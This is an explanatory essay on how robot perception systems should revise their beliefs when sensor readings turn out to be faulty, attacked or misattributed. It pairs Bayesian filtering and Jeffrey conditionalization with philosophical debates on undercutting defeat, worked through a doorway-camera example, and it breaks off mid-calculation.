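# How AI Perception Systems Should Update When Sensor Inputs Are Corrupted or Misattributed

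## How a perception system turns sensor readings into beliefs

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor signals into estimates of the machine's surroundings. Robots, self-driving cars and burglar alarms all contain one. The estimates are beliefs only in the sense that they are stored probabilities for statements such as "the doorway ahead is clear". Other parts of the machine use these probabilities to plan and act, usually with no independent way to check them.

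Sensors break, attackers tamper with them, and software sometimes files a reading under the wrong source. Often the system can discover the problem only after it has used the reading. Philosophy, probability theory and engineering all address what the system should then believe. Philosophers, for example, study evidence that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Work in all three fields builds on the ordinary case, in which the sensor works as its designers expected.

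### From light to a reading

Suppose a robot points a camera at a doorway. The camera's opening admits only some of the light rays bouncing off the door frame, because the picture would blur if every pixel collected light from everywhere. Each pixel gathers light during the exposure and passes the result to amplifiers (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, divide a camera into five parts: the lens, the body, a colour filter, the light-sensitive chip, and a processor that reconstructs the full-colour image. Another program in the robot then examines the image and outputs one word, "clear" or "blocked".

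That whole path, including the wiring and software, is a channel, and the word it outputs is a reading. A scratched lens, a dead pixel or a bug in the image processor can each change the reading, and a "clear" caused by one of these faults looks exactly like a "clear" from a working channel.

A sensor reading is not yet a belief about the world. Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* describes perception as a process that begins with the stimulation of sensors and ends with beliefs about the surroundings. Near the end of that process, it separates the percept, the state in which things appear a certain way to the agent, from the agent's first belief about the world. In his view, if percepts produced beliefs automatically, without inference, no reasoning could correct those beliefs. A robot has the same problem if it replaces "the camera reported clear" with "the doorway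 is clear" and discards the first statement, because it then has no record of the camera's report to reconsider when the camera turns out to be broken.

### Bayes' rule and the doorway

To turn the reading into a probability, the system needs a sensor model, which gives the probability of each possible reading given each possible state of the world. Russell and Norvig (2002), in *Probabilistic Reasoning over Time*, stress that this model runs from cause to effect. Their example is a security guard in an underground installation whose only evidence of the weather is whether the director arrives with an umbrella. Rain causes the director to bring the umbrella, so the guard has to reason backwards from the umbrella to the rain.

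Bayes' rule does the reasoning backwards. Call the probability of a state before the reading the prior, and its probability after the reading the posterior. Then

$$P(\text{state}\mid\text{reading})=\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{state})\;P(\text{state})}{P(\text{reading})}.$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the sensor model, and the second is the prior. The denominator is the probability of getting that reading, summed over all the states that could have produced it. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

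Now put numbers on the doorway. Before looking, the robot gives probability 0.5 to the doorway being clear. Its camera, when working, reports "clear" with probability 0.9 if the doorway is clear and 0.1 if it is blocked. The camera reports "clear". If the robot knows that the camera is working, then

$$P(\text{clear}\mid\text{"clear"})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.50}=0.9.$$

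So the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Only the ratio of the two sensor-model probabilities matters. The reading is nine times as likely from a clear doorway as from a blocked one, so it multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. *Class Meeting 03*, a University of Chicago class page on robot state estimation, has a similar example with a less reliable camera, which reports "open" with probability 0.6 for an open door and 0.2 for a closed one. The ratio is three, so the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

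The posterior then serves as the prior for the next reading. A second "clear" raises the odds to 81:1, a probability of about 0.988, and a "blocked" after that brings them back to 9:1. This arithmetic assumes that, given the true state of the doorway, the camera's errors are independent from one frame to the next. A smear on the lens breaks that assumption because it causes the same mistake in every frame. If the system still treats the frames as independent, ten "clear" readings, which take a third of a second at 30 frames per second, give odds of more than three billion to one.

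The world also changes between readings. Gammelli and colleagues set out the standard method, the Bayes filter, which alternates between predicting how the state has changed since the last reading and correcting that prediction with the new reading. In the umbrella example, rain or dry weather persists from one day to the next with probability 0.7, and the director brings an umbrella with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.2 otherwise. An umbrella on the first day raises the guard's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.818. By the next morning it falls to 0.627, because the weather may have changed, and a second umbrella raises it to 0.883. The filter keeps a single running estimate, which now includes the effect of the first day's umbrella.

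### Fusion

Most machines have several channels, and fusion is the combining of their readings into one estimate. For a state $x$ and readings $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the usual rule is

$$P(x\mid z_1,z_2,\dots)\;\propto\;P(x)\prod_i P(z_i\mid x).$$

The system starts from the prior and multiplies in one sensor-model term for each channel. If the robot has a second sensor as reliable as the camera, two "clear" readings give a probability of 0.988 for "clear", while one "clear" and one "blocked" reading cancel and leave it at 0.5. Combining sensors helps most when they have different weaknesses. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of pairing radar, which measures distance better than sideways position, with a camera, which has the opposite strengths.

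The product again assumes that the channels err independently once the state is fixed, which may not hold for sensors that share a clock, a mounting or software. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion methods can also mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, adds that an attacker can target the fusion step itself by exploiting its rules for reconciling conflicting data.

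### A variable for the state of the sensor

Everything so far assumes that the sensor model is correct. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to add a fault variable that represents whether the channel is working, broken or under attack. The system cannot observe this variable directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, as it does for the doorway.

Russell and Norvig use a robot that monitors its own battery to show why a sensor model should account for failures. The meter gives twenty readings of 5, which means full, and then drops to 0. If the model allows only small errors, two zeros make the robot practically certain that the battery is empty, because it has no other way to explain them. If the model also allows an occasional wild reading, the robot can discount a brief glitch, but a longer run of zeros still convinces it that the battery is empty. With a variable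 for a broken meter, a long run of zeros instead raises the probability that the meter has failed. The robot then estimates the charge from what it knows about how fast batteries normally discharge.

In the doorway example, the robot assigns probability 0.05 to the camera being broken. A broken camera reports "clear" half the time whether the doorway is clear or blocked, so its reports carry no information about the doorway. The posterior of 0.9 assumed that the camera works. A robot that accounts for the possibility that it is broken should have a posterior slightly below 0.9.

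### Noise, and four ways for the sensor model to be wrong

Even a working camera misreports the doorway one time in ten. The sensor model already accounts for this ordinary noise, which is why the belief stopped at 0.9. If the robot's engineers later read about this error rate in the manual, the belief should stay at 0.9.

A sensor input is corrupted when its relation to the world is no longer the one the sensor model assumes, so the line between noise and corruption depends on what the designers put into the model. Gammelli and colleagues note that engineers commonly assume random errors that average zero and spread symmetrically around a single peak. They give sonar as a counterexample, because some materials reflect its pulses in a way that makes distances come out too long, which gives the errors a second peak on one side. Under a model with one symmetric peak, these readings count as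 corrupted even though the sonar works properly.

Possenti and colleagues also count fog and rain as faults, although the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 uses the word more strictly. They sort faults by whether they come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or a combination of these. Sorting by origin is useful for repairs, but for deciding what to believe, it is more useful to sort faults by what has happened to the link between the reading and the world. There are four cases to distinguish.

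A random fault breaks the link by chance. For example, a doorbell with a loose wire rings at odd moments, whether or not anyone is at the door. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from those that leave it running but sending wrong data, such as readings that are stuck at one value or far too noisy. The broken camera in the doorway example has the second kind of fault.

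A reading with a steady bias is still linked to the true value, but it is shifted. You can still use a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy to check whether you have gained weight since last week. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) models such errors with a straight line, $Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X$. An offset error in $\beta_0$ moves every reading by the same amount, while a gain error in $\beta_1$ stretches or shrinks the readings. If either error changes over time, the sensor drifts. Someone who knows $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ can correct the error and recover nearly all the information in the reading.

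An attacker can make a sensor's errors depend on the truth in a way that random faults do not. Suppose an attacker forces the camera to report "clear" whenever the doorway is blocked and otherwise leaves it alone. A robot that knew this should lower its probability that the doorway is clear from 0.5 to about 0.47 on seeing "clear", because the camera always gives that report when the doorway is blocked but only 90 per cent of the time when it is clear. A report of "blocked" would prove that the doorway is clear, since the camera could no longer give that report when the doorway was blocked. Real attackers rarely have such complete control, but *SoK* describes attacks that insert phantom points into the output of a lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser pulses.

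The last case is misattribution, in which the system assigns a reading to the wrong sensor, quantity, object, time or speaker. For example, a laboratory might measure two patients' blood samples correctly but swap the names on the results. Each result is still good evidence, but about the other patient. A mapping robot can make the same mistake when it matches a measurement to the wrong landmark.

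### Four questions in one

When a robot learns that its camera was faulty, "how should it update?" can mean at least four things:

1. What should it now believe about the doorway?
2. How sure should it be?
3. What should it do with the beliefs that it has already built on the camera's readings?
4. How should it treat the camera's next reading?

The answer to question 1 can change without the answer to question 2 changing, and vice versa. Suppose a rangefinder is the robot's only source for the distance to a wall, and it reads 4 metres. The robot then learns that the rangefinder's errors spread three times as widely as its model specified, though they still centre on the true distance. Its best estimate stays at 4 metres, but the margin of error triples. If the robot instead learned that the device reads exactly 20 centimetres too long, the estimate would move to 3.8 metres and the margin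 of error would stay the same. Pollock allows for a change in confidence alone. In his account, evidence that perception is less reliable than usual should weaken the inference from a percept without necessarily blocking it.

Question 3 is about the past. The robot may already have marked the doorway as clear on its map, planned a route through it and passed the map to a second robot. Or suppose the guard learns on the second day that the director carried the first day's umbrella to win a bet, so it was not evidence about the weather. His probability of rain should fall from 0.883 to 0.818, the result of one informative umbrella. To make that correction, he needs to know which observations went into the 0.883 and what each one contributed.

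Ignoring a faulty sensor answers only question 4. Suppose the robot switches off its camera after the report of "clear". This stops new bad readings, but the belief of 0.9 is still in memory, the route still runs through the doorway, and the next calculation will use 0.9 as its prior. If the camera was already broken when it made the report, the robot also needs to correct its belief. With no other evidence, the belief should return to 0.5. If a second sensor of equal quality had also reported "clear", the fused belief of 0.988 should fall to 0.9.

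Ignoring the sensor can be the wrong policy even for future readings. The bathroom scale that reads heavy needs two kilos subtracted, and the swapped blood results need their names exchanged. If a robot ignored its camera because it knew about the attacker at the doorway, it would discard a report of "blocked", which under that attack is enough to determine whether the doorway is blocked.

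## Undercutting defeat: losing the support of a perception

When the robot learns that its camera was broken, its confidence that the doorway is clear should fall from 0.9, even though the robot has learned nothing new about the doorway. The camera's report was the only reason that confidence had risen above 0.5. Epistemologists call evidence that removes or weakens a belief's justification a defeater. Most follow Pollock in recognising two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is evidence that the belief's ground does not support it.

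McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, illustrates rebutting and undercutting defeaters with a news story. Suppose you read on Buzzfeed that an official got a witness to lie under oath. If two major newspapers later report independently that the official did not, you have a rebutting defeater. If you learn instead that Buzzfeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal stake, you have an undercutting defeater, which removes your reason to think the official guilty without giving you a new reason to think him innocent.

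Rebutting and undercutting evidence can have the same immediate effect. A report of "blocked" from a second, equally reliable sensor returns the robot's belief to 0.5, and so does a message that the camera was broken. They differ when more evidence of the same kind arrives. Another independent report of "blocked" lowers the rebutted belief to 0.1, but another message that the camera was broken changes nothing, because the robot has already discounted the camera's report.

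### Pollock and Cruz's definitions

Pollock's mature definitions appear in a 1999 book with Joseph Cruz. They treat reasons as mental states, which can be beliefs or experiences, and build up the definitions in steps:

- A state M is a reason to believe Q if someone could become justified in believing Q on the basis of M.
- Another state M\* defeats this reason if M and M\* together are not a reason to believe Q.
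- M\* is a rebutting defeater if it defeats the reason and is itself a reason to believe that Q is false.
- M\* is an undercutting defeater if it defeats the reason and is itself a reason to doubt or deny a particular link between M and Q. If M is a belief that P, the link is that P would not be true unless Q were true. If M is an experience, the link is that the person would not be in M unless Q were true.

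For the robot, the camera's output corresponds to a perceptual experience. The link between that output and the doorway is that the camera would not have output "clear" unless the doorway were clear. Learning that the camera is broken gives the robot a reason to doubt this link.

Pollock and Cruz shorten the link to "P guarantees Q". Taken literally, this is too strong for any real sensor, because even a working camera sometimes errs. Its reports never guarantee anything, so the error rate in its manual would count as an undercutting defeater for every belief based on it. The definition works better if "guarantees" is read as "supports". McGrath uses the two words interchangeably, because the undercutters he has in mind are reasons to deny even strong support.

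Another weakness is that it counts a state as a reason only if that state could justify the belief by itself. Comesaña, in *Empirical Justification and Defeasibility*, calls this requirement atomism and finds it implausible. Atomism causes trouble in the case of the attacker who forces the camera to report "clear" whenever the doorway is blocked. News of the attack is not by itself a reason to think that the doorway is blocked, so it is not a rebutting defeater. Yet it turns a report of "clear" into weak evidence that the doorway is blocked, which is more than undercutting is supposed to do.

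### The milk taster

Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, argues that information can satisfy Pollock's condition without removing a person's justification. His best-known example is a woman who tastes some milk to check whether it has gone off. Like most people, she relies on smell more than taste, but she believes that smell plays no part in her judgement. She decides that the milk is fine, and then someone she trusts tells her that she is having random hallucinations of smell. This gives her a reason to deny that her overall experience, including the smell, came about because the milk was fine. Sturgeon thinks that she can rationally go on believing that the milk is fine because, as far as she knows, smell played no part in her judgement.

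McGrath points out a flaw in this version. The woman could reason that she would not have had that taste unless the milk were fine, and that a hallucinated smell does not affect this. He changes the example so that she relies on smell alone but thinks she relies on taste alone. Sturgeon also has a case that avoids this flaw, in which a worker sorts two kinds of object on a conveyor belt by smell while believing that she sorts them by sight.

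Pollock could reply that his definition requires an undercutting defeater to be a defeater in the first place, so if the taster keeps her justification, the news about her nose was never an undercutter. But McGrath treats this requirement as redundant, because Pollock and Cruz seem to hold that the defeat comes from doubt about the link. Keeping the requirement would protect the definition from the example but leave the defeat unexplained.

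Sturgeon's own explanation is that undercutting requires you to have a belief about the source of your belief. News that a source is untrustworthy undercuts your belief exactly when you are committed to a strong link between the two, even if that commitment is false. If the milk taster hears that her sense of taste is unreliable, she should give up her belief, even though it actually came from her sense of smell. Rebutting defeaters don't require a belief about the source, so Sturgeon concludes that the two kinds of defeater work in fundamentally different ways.

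He supports this with an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar about to look at a house expects to break in if it has no alarm and to stay out if it has one. He looks and seems to see an alarm. He should now stop thinking that whether he breaks in depends on whether there really is an alarm, because a real alarm could have deterred him only through what he saw, and he has finished looking. To make this adjustment, he has to register that his new belief about the alarm came from looking. Sturgeon infers that people routinely register the source of a perceptual belief when they form it. The story makes it plausible that they often do, but it does not show that a belief without such a record cannot be undercut. For that claim, Sturgeon still relies on the milk taster example.

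### Casullo's defence of Pollock

Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, argues that Sturgeon has not shown Pollock's account to be too strong or too weak, that Sturgeon's own account is both too strong and too weak, and that rebutting and undercutting defeaters do not work in fundamentally different ways.

Casullo's argument about the supposed difference, which McGrath quotes, begins with rebuttal. Suppose one source justifies you in believing that P, and another justifies you to exactly the same degree in believing that P is false. Does the evidence against P defeat your justification even if you have no view about how the two sources compare? You might say that it does so only if you believe, or justifiably believe, that the two degrees are equal, or you might say that it does so regardless. Sturgeon has to give the second answer, because he thinks that rebuttal works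 without higher-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and their grounds. Casullo then asks why the same should not be true of undercutting.

This puts the burden on Sturgeon, but the milk taster example gives him some support. Evidence that the milk is sour conflicts with the belief that it is fine, whatever the taster thinks about her senses. Evidence about her nose bears on the belief only because the belief came from her nose, and arguably she has to be aware of this before the evidence gives her a reason to change her mind. McGrath agrees that rebuttal needs no higher-order belief, since young children and animals can have their beliefs rebutted without any grasp of such matters. But he thinks both sides have mislabelled the dispute. Following Comesaña, he notes that the defeat Sturgeon describes depends on where a person thinks her belief came from, and can occur even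 when its actual ground is good. McGrath calls this a third kind of defeat, higher-order defeat, in which a person gets a reason to think that her belief rests on something unreliable.

### Inferred beliefs and direct ones

McGrath thinks Pollock was right about beliefs inferred from other beliefs. He uses an example of Sturgeon's in which a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen Texans how they will vote. Since 87 per cent say Republican, she infers that roughly 87 per cent of all Texans will vote that way. She then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. (In Pollock and Cruz's original example, a random sample of Indianapolis voters happens by chance to contain only people who earn more than $100,000 a year.) The pollster should give up her conclusion whether or not she has ever thought about what it is based on. McGrath says she is answerable for its actual basis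 even if she wrongly believes she based it on something else.

One of his explanations relies on the taking condition, the principle that you can infer a conclusion from a premise only if you take the premise to support the conclusion. On this explanation, the pollster cannot properly do so once she knows about the coins. The principle would also explain why it sounds incoherent to argue "P, so Q, but P does not support Q". However, it is hard to say what taking is. If it is a belief, it presumably needs its own justification, which threatens a regress. If it is only a matter of how things seem, it is hard to see what would be improper about it, because things can still seem a certain way to someone who knows better.

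McGrath's other explanation does not rely on the reasoner taking the premise to support the conclusion. On this explanation, a reason to doubt that the premise supports the conclusion simply makes it improper to infer the conclusion. This is hard to deny, but it comes close to restating the fact it was meant to explain.

McGrath argues that neither explanation works for beliefs formed directly from experience. Taking A to support B leads you to believe B only if you already accept A, and a person who sees a red wall normally forms a belief about the wall, not about her experience. If she comes to doubt the link between the experience and the wall, she can conclude only that *if* she relies on this experience, her belief may well be unreliable. The milk taster can accept the same conditional about smell and keep her belief, because she does not think she relies on smell. McGrath concludes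 that direct beliefs are not open to undercutting of Pollock's kind, and that the nearest thing to it is higher-order defeat.

The contrast is open to question because the milk taster resembles the pollster who is mistaken about her basis. Both hear that their actual basis is worthless, and both think this does not matter because they believe they relied on something else. Yet McGrath requires the pollster to give up her belief and lets the taster keep hers. He can reply that inferring is something the pollster does, so we can criticise her for doing it badly. But this reply is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts that the milk taster keeps her justification.

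McGrath himself grants that the taster falls short of an ideal thinker, who would know her own sources, but he denies that this makes her belief any less justified. He is more troubled by another consequence. Suppose you are looking at an eggplant and learn that there are convincing fakes all around. If your belief that it is an eggplant came directly from experience, this news can defeat it only if you also believe that you are relying on your experience. McGrath finds this implausible, because you would naturally say that this looks like an eggplant but could easily be a fake, without mentioning your own mind. He therefore suggests that many perceptual beliefs are inferences after all, from "this looks like an eggplant" to "this is an eggplant". He leaves open questions such as what a look is and whether anyone really reasons this way.

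### What the robot needs to know about itself

Now suppose the robot has a sonar as well as a camera, and its map marks the doorway as clear with probability 0.9. The mark came from the camera. The robot then receives a message that one of the sensors was broken all morning. The table shows whether the message defeats the belief, depending on what the robot recorded as the source of the mark.

| Recorded source | Message | Pollock | Sturgeon | McGrath, if the belief is inferred | McGrath, if the belief is direct |
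|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (correct) | Camera broken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as higher-order defeat |
| None | Camera broken | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sonar (wrong) | Camera broken | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sonar (wrong) | Sonar broken | No | Yes | Yes, as higher-order defeat | Yes, as higher-order defeat |

A robot that keeps only a running estimate has no record of where the estimate came from. On Sturgeon's view, news of a broken camera defeats none of this robot's beliefs, and it can justifiably keep the 0.9. On Pollock's view, the belief has lost its support even though the robot cannot tell which of its beliefs the news affects.

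Melis (2016), in *Undermining Defeat and Propositional Justification*, shows how both could be right. He agrees with Sturgeon that this kind of defeat depends on a commitment about the belief's source, but he thinks the believer need not be aware of that commitment. When you read the time from your watch, you are committed to the watch being reliable even if you never think about it. For cases where you are wrong about a belief's source, Melis distinguishes the justification you have from the one you think you have, and evidence can defeat either. In the table's third row, the robot has lost its actual justification but not its supposed one. Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, likewise argues that whether undercutting requires a higher-order commitment depends on what is being defeated, because a belief can fail to be rational in more than one way.

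Both points matter to an engineer. If the doorway is blocked, the robot will drive into the obstacle whichever theory of justification is correct, so it matters whether the belief still has support. But the robot can act on news about the camera only if something, such as a provenance record, connects the belief with the camera. Melis also distinguishes defects in a source from mistakes in a particular process, such as a good mathematician's error in one proof. The equivalent for the robot is a single corrupted frame from a sound camera. To respond to news of a corrupted frame, the robot needs a record that identifies the frame as well as the camera.

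Melis holds that unreflective agents, which cannot think about their own beliefs, cannot suffer this kind of defeat. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, rejects the argument that undercutting defeaters show that a creature needs the concept of belief in order to respond to reasons. Robots give some support to Hofmann. An engineer can tag each mark on the map with the sensor that produced it and add a rule that resets the camera's marks when a fault report arrives. A robot that follows the rule responds correctly to an undercutter without reflecting on its beliefs. Melis ties commitments to what an agent would accept on reflection, so the tag may not count as a commitment, but it serves the same function.

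### Whether a robot infers

In McGrath's division, it matters whether the robot infers its belief from the reading. Pollock thinks the human step from experience to belief is enough like inference to be called inference, because we can attend to an experience and ask how good a reason it gives us. The case is stronger for a robot that uses Bayes' rule. It stores the camera's report as a separate item, and its sensor model specifies how strongly each report supports each conclusion. This is roughly what the taking condition requires, and the taking consists of a few stored numbers. If the camera turns out to be broken, the probabilities of a "clear" report change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. The same calculation then returns 0.5, without using any belief about the robot's own beliefs.

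A neural network that turns pixels directly into "clear" or "blocked" is harder to classify. It may contain nothing that corresponds to an accepted premise, or to a separate estimate of how well that premise supports the conclusion. If so, its output is more like the milk taster's belief. If McGrath is right about her, information that the lens is scratched can defeat the output only if another component records where the output came from.

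Even a robot that uses Bayes' rule can lose the benefit if it enters the wrong thing as evidence. On Comesaña's account, when you have an experience of a red wall, your reason is the wall's being red, rather than the fact that you had the experience. Learning that red light is shining on the wall is irrelevant to that reason. He accepts that you therefore remain justified in believing the wall is red, and he doubts that undercutting as Pollock conceived it exists. Whatever its merits for people, this account would be hazardous to build into a robot, for the same reason that a robot shouldn't discard the camera's report and keep only the conclusion. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has raised a similar puzzle for Bayesian updating.

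Misattributed readings need a further category. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of Mark, who believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife told him that Peter, an expert, had said so. Mark then discovers that the diagnosis came from John, who knows little about computers. He learns that Peter never gave an opinion, but not that the hardware is sound or that Peter's opinion would be any less reliable. Similarly, if the robot finds that a "clear" reading attributed to its camera came from another device, it should give up the premise that the camera reported "clear" but leave the camera's sensor model unchanged.

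### False alarms and defeated defeaters

A fault report can be wrong. If the message about the broken camera was meant for a different robot, the robot that received it should return its confidence to 0.9, provided it still has the original reading. Philosophers call this correction a defeater-defeater.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which you keep believing the original defeater after the correction. You see blue widgets on an assembly line and then learn that a blue light is shining on them. You carry one out of the light and see that it is still blue. You still believe that the blue light is shining on the line, but this no longer gives you a reason to doubt the widget's colour. For a machine that stores its reasons, this differs from a withdrawn alarm. Withdrawing the alarm makes the old reading trustworthy again. Here the machine relies on a new reading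 taken outside the blue light, and if that reading later fails, the machine cannot return to the old one, because the blue light still makes it unreliable.

The philosopher Michael Bergmann also describes information that becomes a defeater only when you later learn something else. Suppose the robot stores a report that "unit 7" has failed. Its belief about the doorway is unaffected until it looks up the wiring plan and finds that unit 7 is the doorway camera. A robot that checks each fault report only on arrival would miss this connection.

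Other defeaters are misleading. In a much-discussed case, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother is claiming that Tom was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library. She is a compulsive liar, and there is no twin. You still seem to know that Tom took the book, so her claim does not destroy your knowledge merely by existing. But if she tells you the story and you don't know that she lies, you lose your justification until you find out that she does. By the same reasoning, a false alarm about a working camera does no harm before it reaches the robot, but it should lower the robot's confidence in its belief once it does. Some philosophers would make an exception for evidence within easy reach, such as unopened letters on your desk, and an unread fault report in the robot's memory seems very similar.

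Philosophers disagree more about whether an unsupported belief can defeat a justified one. Alvin Plantinga imagines someone who, through a mental disorder, comes to believe that his head is made of glass. Plantinga thinks this new belief defeats the person's old belief that he is made of flesh and bone, because holding both would be irrational. William Alston replied that a belief can defeat another only if it has some positive standing of its own and more warrant than the belief it defeats. Bergmann accepts something like this as advice about which belief to give up, but he maintains that someone who believes, however irrationally, that he is a brain in a vat is not justified in believing that he has hands.

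Tiozzo, in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, argues that unjustified beliefs can be defeaters by distinguishing the requirement that one's beliefs fit together from the requirement that they fit the evidence. Graham and Lyons, in *The Structure of Defeat*, deny that defeaters of this kind exist as epistemologists usually understand them. Bergmann counts a belief as defeated when the believer consciously takes it to be defeated, but *Objectivist conditions for defeat and evolutionary debunking arguments* (2019) argues that this is not enough.

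For the robot, the unsupported belief might come from a fault flag raised by a software bug. The robot cannot coherently believe that its camera is useless and also keep the 0.9 confidence it based on the camera. But it can restore coherence by dropping either one, and Alston's comparison of warrant is a better guide to which than a rule of always trusting the flag. Under such a rule, anyone able to fake a fault flag could make the robot disregard its camera without tampering with the camera itself.

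### Whether a false alarm destroys knowledge

Externalists hold that knowledge depends on facts that the believer may be unable to check, such as the reliability of the process that produced the belief. A false report that a camera is broken does not make the camera less reliable, so it is unclear why a robot that knew the doorway was clear before the report should stop knowing it afterwards. Many externalists still accept that a warning can destroy knowledge. Alvin Goldman, for example, adds a condition that the believer must not justifiably think that the belief was formed unreliably, but this condition does not follow from reliability. An externalist could try to derive it by counting "believing in spite of a warning" as a separate and less reliable process, but would then need a principled reason to call it a different process when the camera and the calculation are the same.

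Alston offers a case in which knowledge seems to survive evidence that its source is unreliable. A man has strong but misleading evidence that his senses have been unreliable for years because of a scientist's experiments on him. As he is about to cross a street, he sees a truck coming and believes his eyes. His eyes are fine and the truck is real, and Alston says the man knows it is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that in Alston's own telling the man momentarily forgets his doubts. The case therefore shows at most that knowledge can survive a warning that one would recall only on reflection, not a warning that one has in mind and overrides. It doesn't cover a machine that checks its fault log before every decision, because that machine never forgets a warning as the man does.

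There is also a positive case for heeding a warning that turns out to be false. In *Dispossessing Defeat*, González de Prado considers people who have good reasons for a belief but get misleading evidence that their reasoning is unreliable. It seems rational for them to become cautious, and he argues that they are not failing to respond to their original reasons, since the misleading evidence can undermine their possession of those reasons. Graf (2025) reaches a related result in *The No Defeater Clause*, which requires that, for a belief to be undefeated, the believer have higher-order evidence that the total evidence supports it. A false alarm can remove this higher-order evidence even if every image from the camera is as good as before.

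The robot, in any case, cannot make its response depend on whether an alarm is misleading, because true and false alarms look the same when they arrive. Suppose that four in five reports of a broken camera are correct. After any such report, the robot's belief that the doorway is clear should be

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.9=0.58.$$

If the alarm was false, an engineer who inspects the camera afterwards can say that 0.9 would have been the better number, but the robot could not have known that at the doorway.

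## Can Bayesian updating represent a perception that is later undermined?

The calculation that gave 0.58 uses Jeffrey conditionalization, a general rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for experiences that leave a person unsure. Ordinary Bayesian updating begins when a person becomes certain of something. But if you glance at a piece of cloth in poor light, you may conclude only that it is probably green and might be blue or violet. Given those new probabilities, Jeffrey's rule gives the corresponding changes to the rest of your beliefs.

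To apply it, divide the possibilities into a partition, which is a set of alternatives $B_1, B_2, \dots$ of which exactly one is true. If experience gives the alternatives new probabilities, the new probability of any statement $A$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A\mid B_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(B_i).$$

In the case of the unreliable fault report, the alternatives were that the camera was broken or that it was working. The probability of a clear doorway was 0.5 if the camera was broken and 0.9 if it was working. If one alternative gets probability 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization.

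The 0.5 and the 0.9 differ only because the camera had already reported "clear". Before the report both were 0.5, since a broken camera doesn't affect whether anything is standing in the doorway. So the report had to raise the robot's probability that the doorway was clear and also make the state of the camera relevant to that probability. In 2009 the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg argued that Jeffrey's rule cannot do both.

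### Rigidity

Jeffrey's rule changes the probabilities of the alternatives, but it leaves alone the probability of everything else given each alternative:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A\mid B_i)=P_{\text{old}}(A\mid B_i).$$

Philosophers call this property rigidity. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* gives a short proof, which substitutes "$A$ and $B_1$" for $A$ in the rule. Because the alternatives exclude one another, every term in the sum is zero except the one for $B_1$, so $P_{\text{new}}(A\,\&\,B_1)=P_{\text{old}}(A\mid B_1)\,P_{\text{new}}(B_1)$. Dividing both sides by $P_{\text{new}}(B_1)$ gives $P_{\text{new}}(A\mid B_1)=P_{\text{old}}(A\mid B_1)$.

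A rigid update also preserves independence. Suppose that $A$ starts out independent of the partition, so that $P_{\text{old}}(A\mid B_i)=P_{\text{old}}(A)$ for every $i$. Then

$$P_{\text{new}}(A)=\sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A)\,P_{\text{new}}(B_i)=P_{\text{old}}(A),$$

because the new probabilities of the alternatives add up to one. By rigidity, $P_{\text{new}}(A\mid B_i)$ also still equals $P_{\text{old}}(A)$. So $P_{\text{new}}(A\mid B_i)=P_{\text{new}}(A)$, and $A$ is as independent of the partition after the update as it was before.

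### Weisberg's puzzle

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, illustrates the puzzle with an example. A man doesn't know what colour his daughter's new bike is, or whether a colleague was joking about having put a drug in his coffee that distorts colour vision. The two questions are unrelated. Then he sees the bike, and it looks green. Evidence that he took the drug is now a reason to doubt that the bike is green. (Writers on this puzzle usually call this "undermining", while Pollock calls it "undercutting".) But if the experience acts directly on the partition "green" and "not green", then by the proof above the drug must remain irrelevant to the bike's colour after he looks, because it was irrelevant before.

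The same thing happens at the doorway if the robot applies the camera's report directly to the partition "clear" and "blocked", raising "clear" to 0.9. The probability of a broken camera was 0.05 whether or not the doorway was clear, and the update leaves it at 0.05 in both cases. The probability that the doorway is clear and the camera broken is therefore 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. When the robot learns that the camera is broken, it calculates 0.045/0.05 and gets 0.9 again. A system that stores "clear, 0.9" and "camera broken, 0.05" as two independent numbers makes the same mistake. It would also fail to raise a cautious estimate of 0.88 if an engineer certified that the camera was in perfect order.

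Weisberg concluded that Jeffrey's rule should be rejected. Jeffrey could avoid this conclusion because he regarded rigidity as a condition that a case must meet before anyone may use the rule. On this view, the man with the bike should not have used it. Weisberg replied that later evidence can undermine almost any perception, so the restricted rule would hardly ever apply to perception, which Jeffrey designed it to handle.

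### Keeping the reading and the fault in the model

The robot can avoid the puzzle by treating the camera's report as something it has learned and calculating the doorway and the fault together. A "clear" report now has two possible explanations, a working camera or a broken one:

$$P(\text{"clear"}\mid\text{clear})=0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.5=0.88,$$
$$P(\text{"clear"}\mid\text{blocked})=0.95\times0.1+0.05\times0.5=0.12.$$

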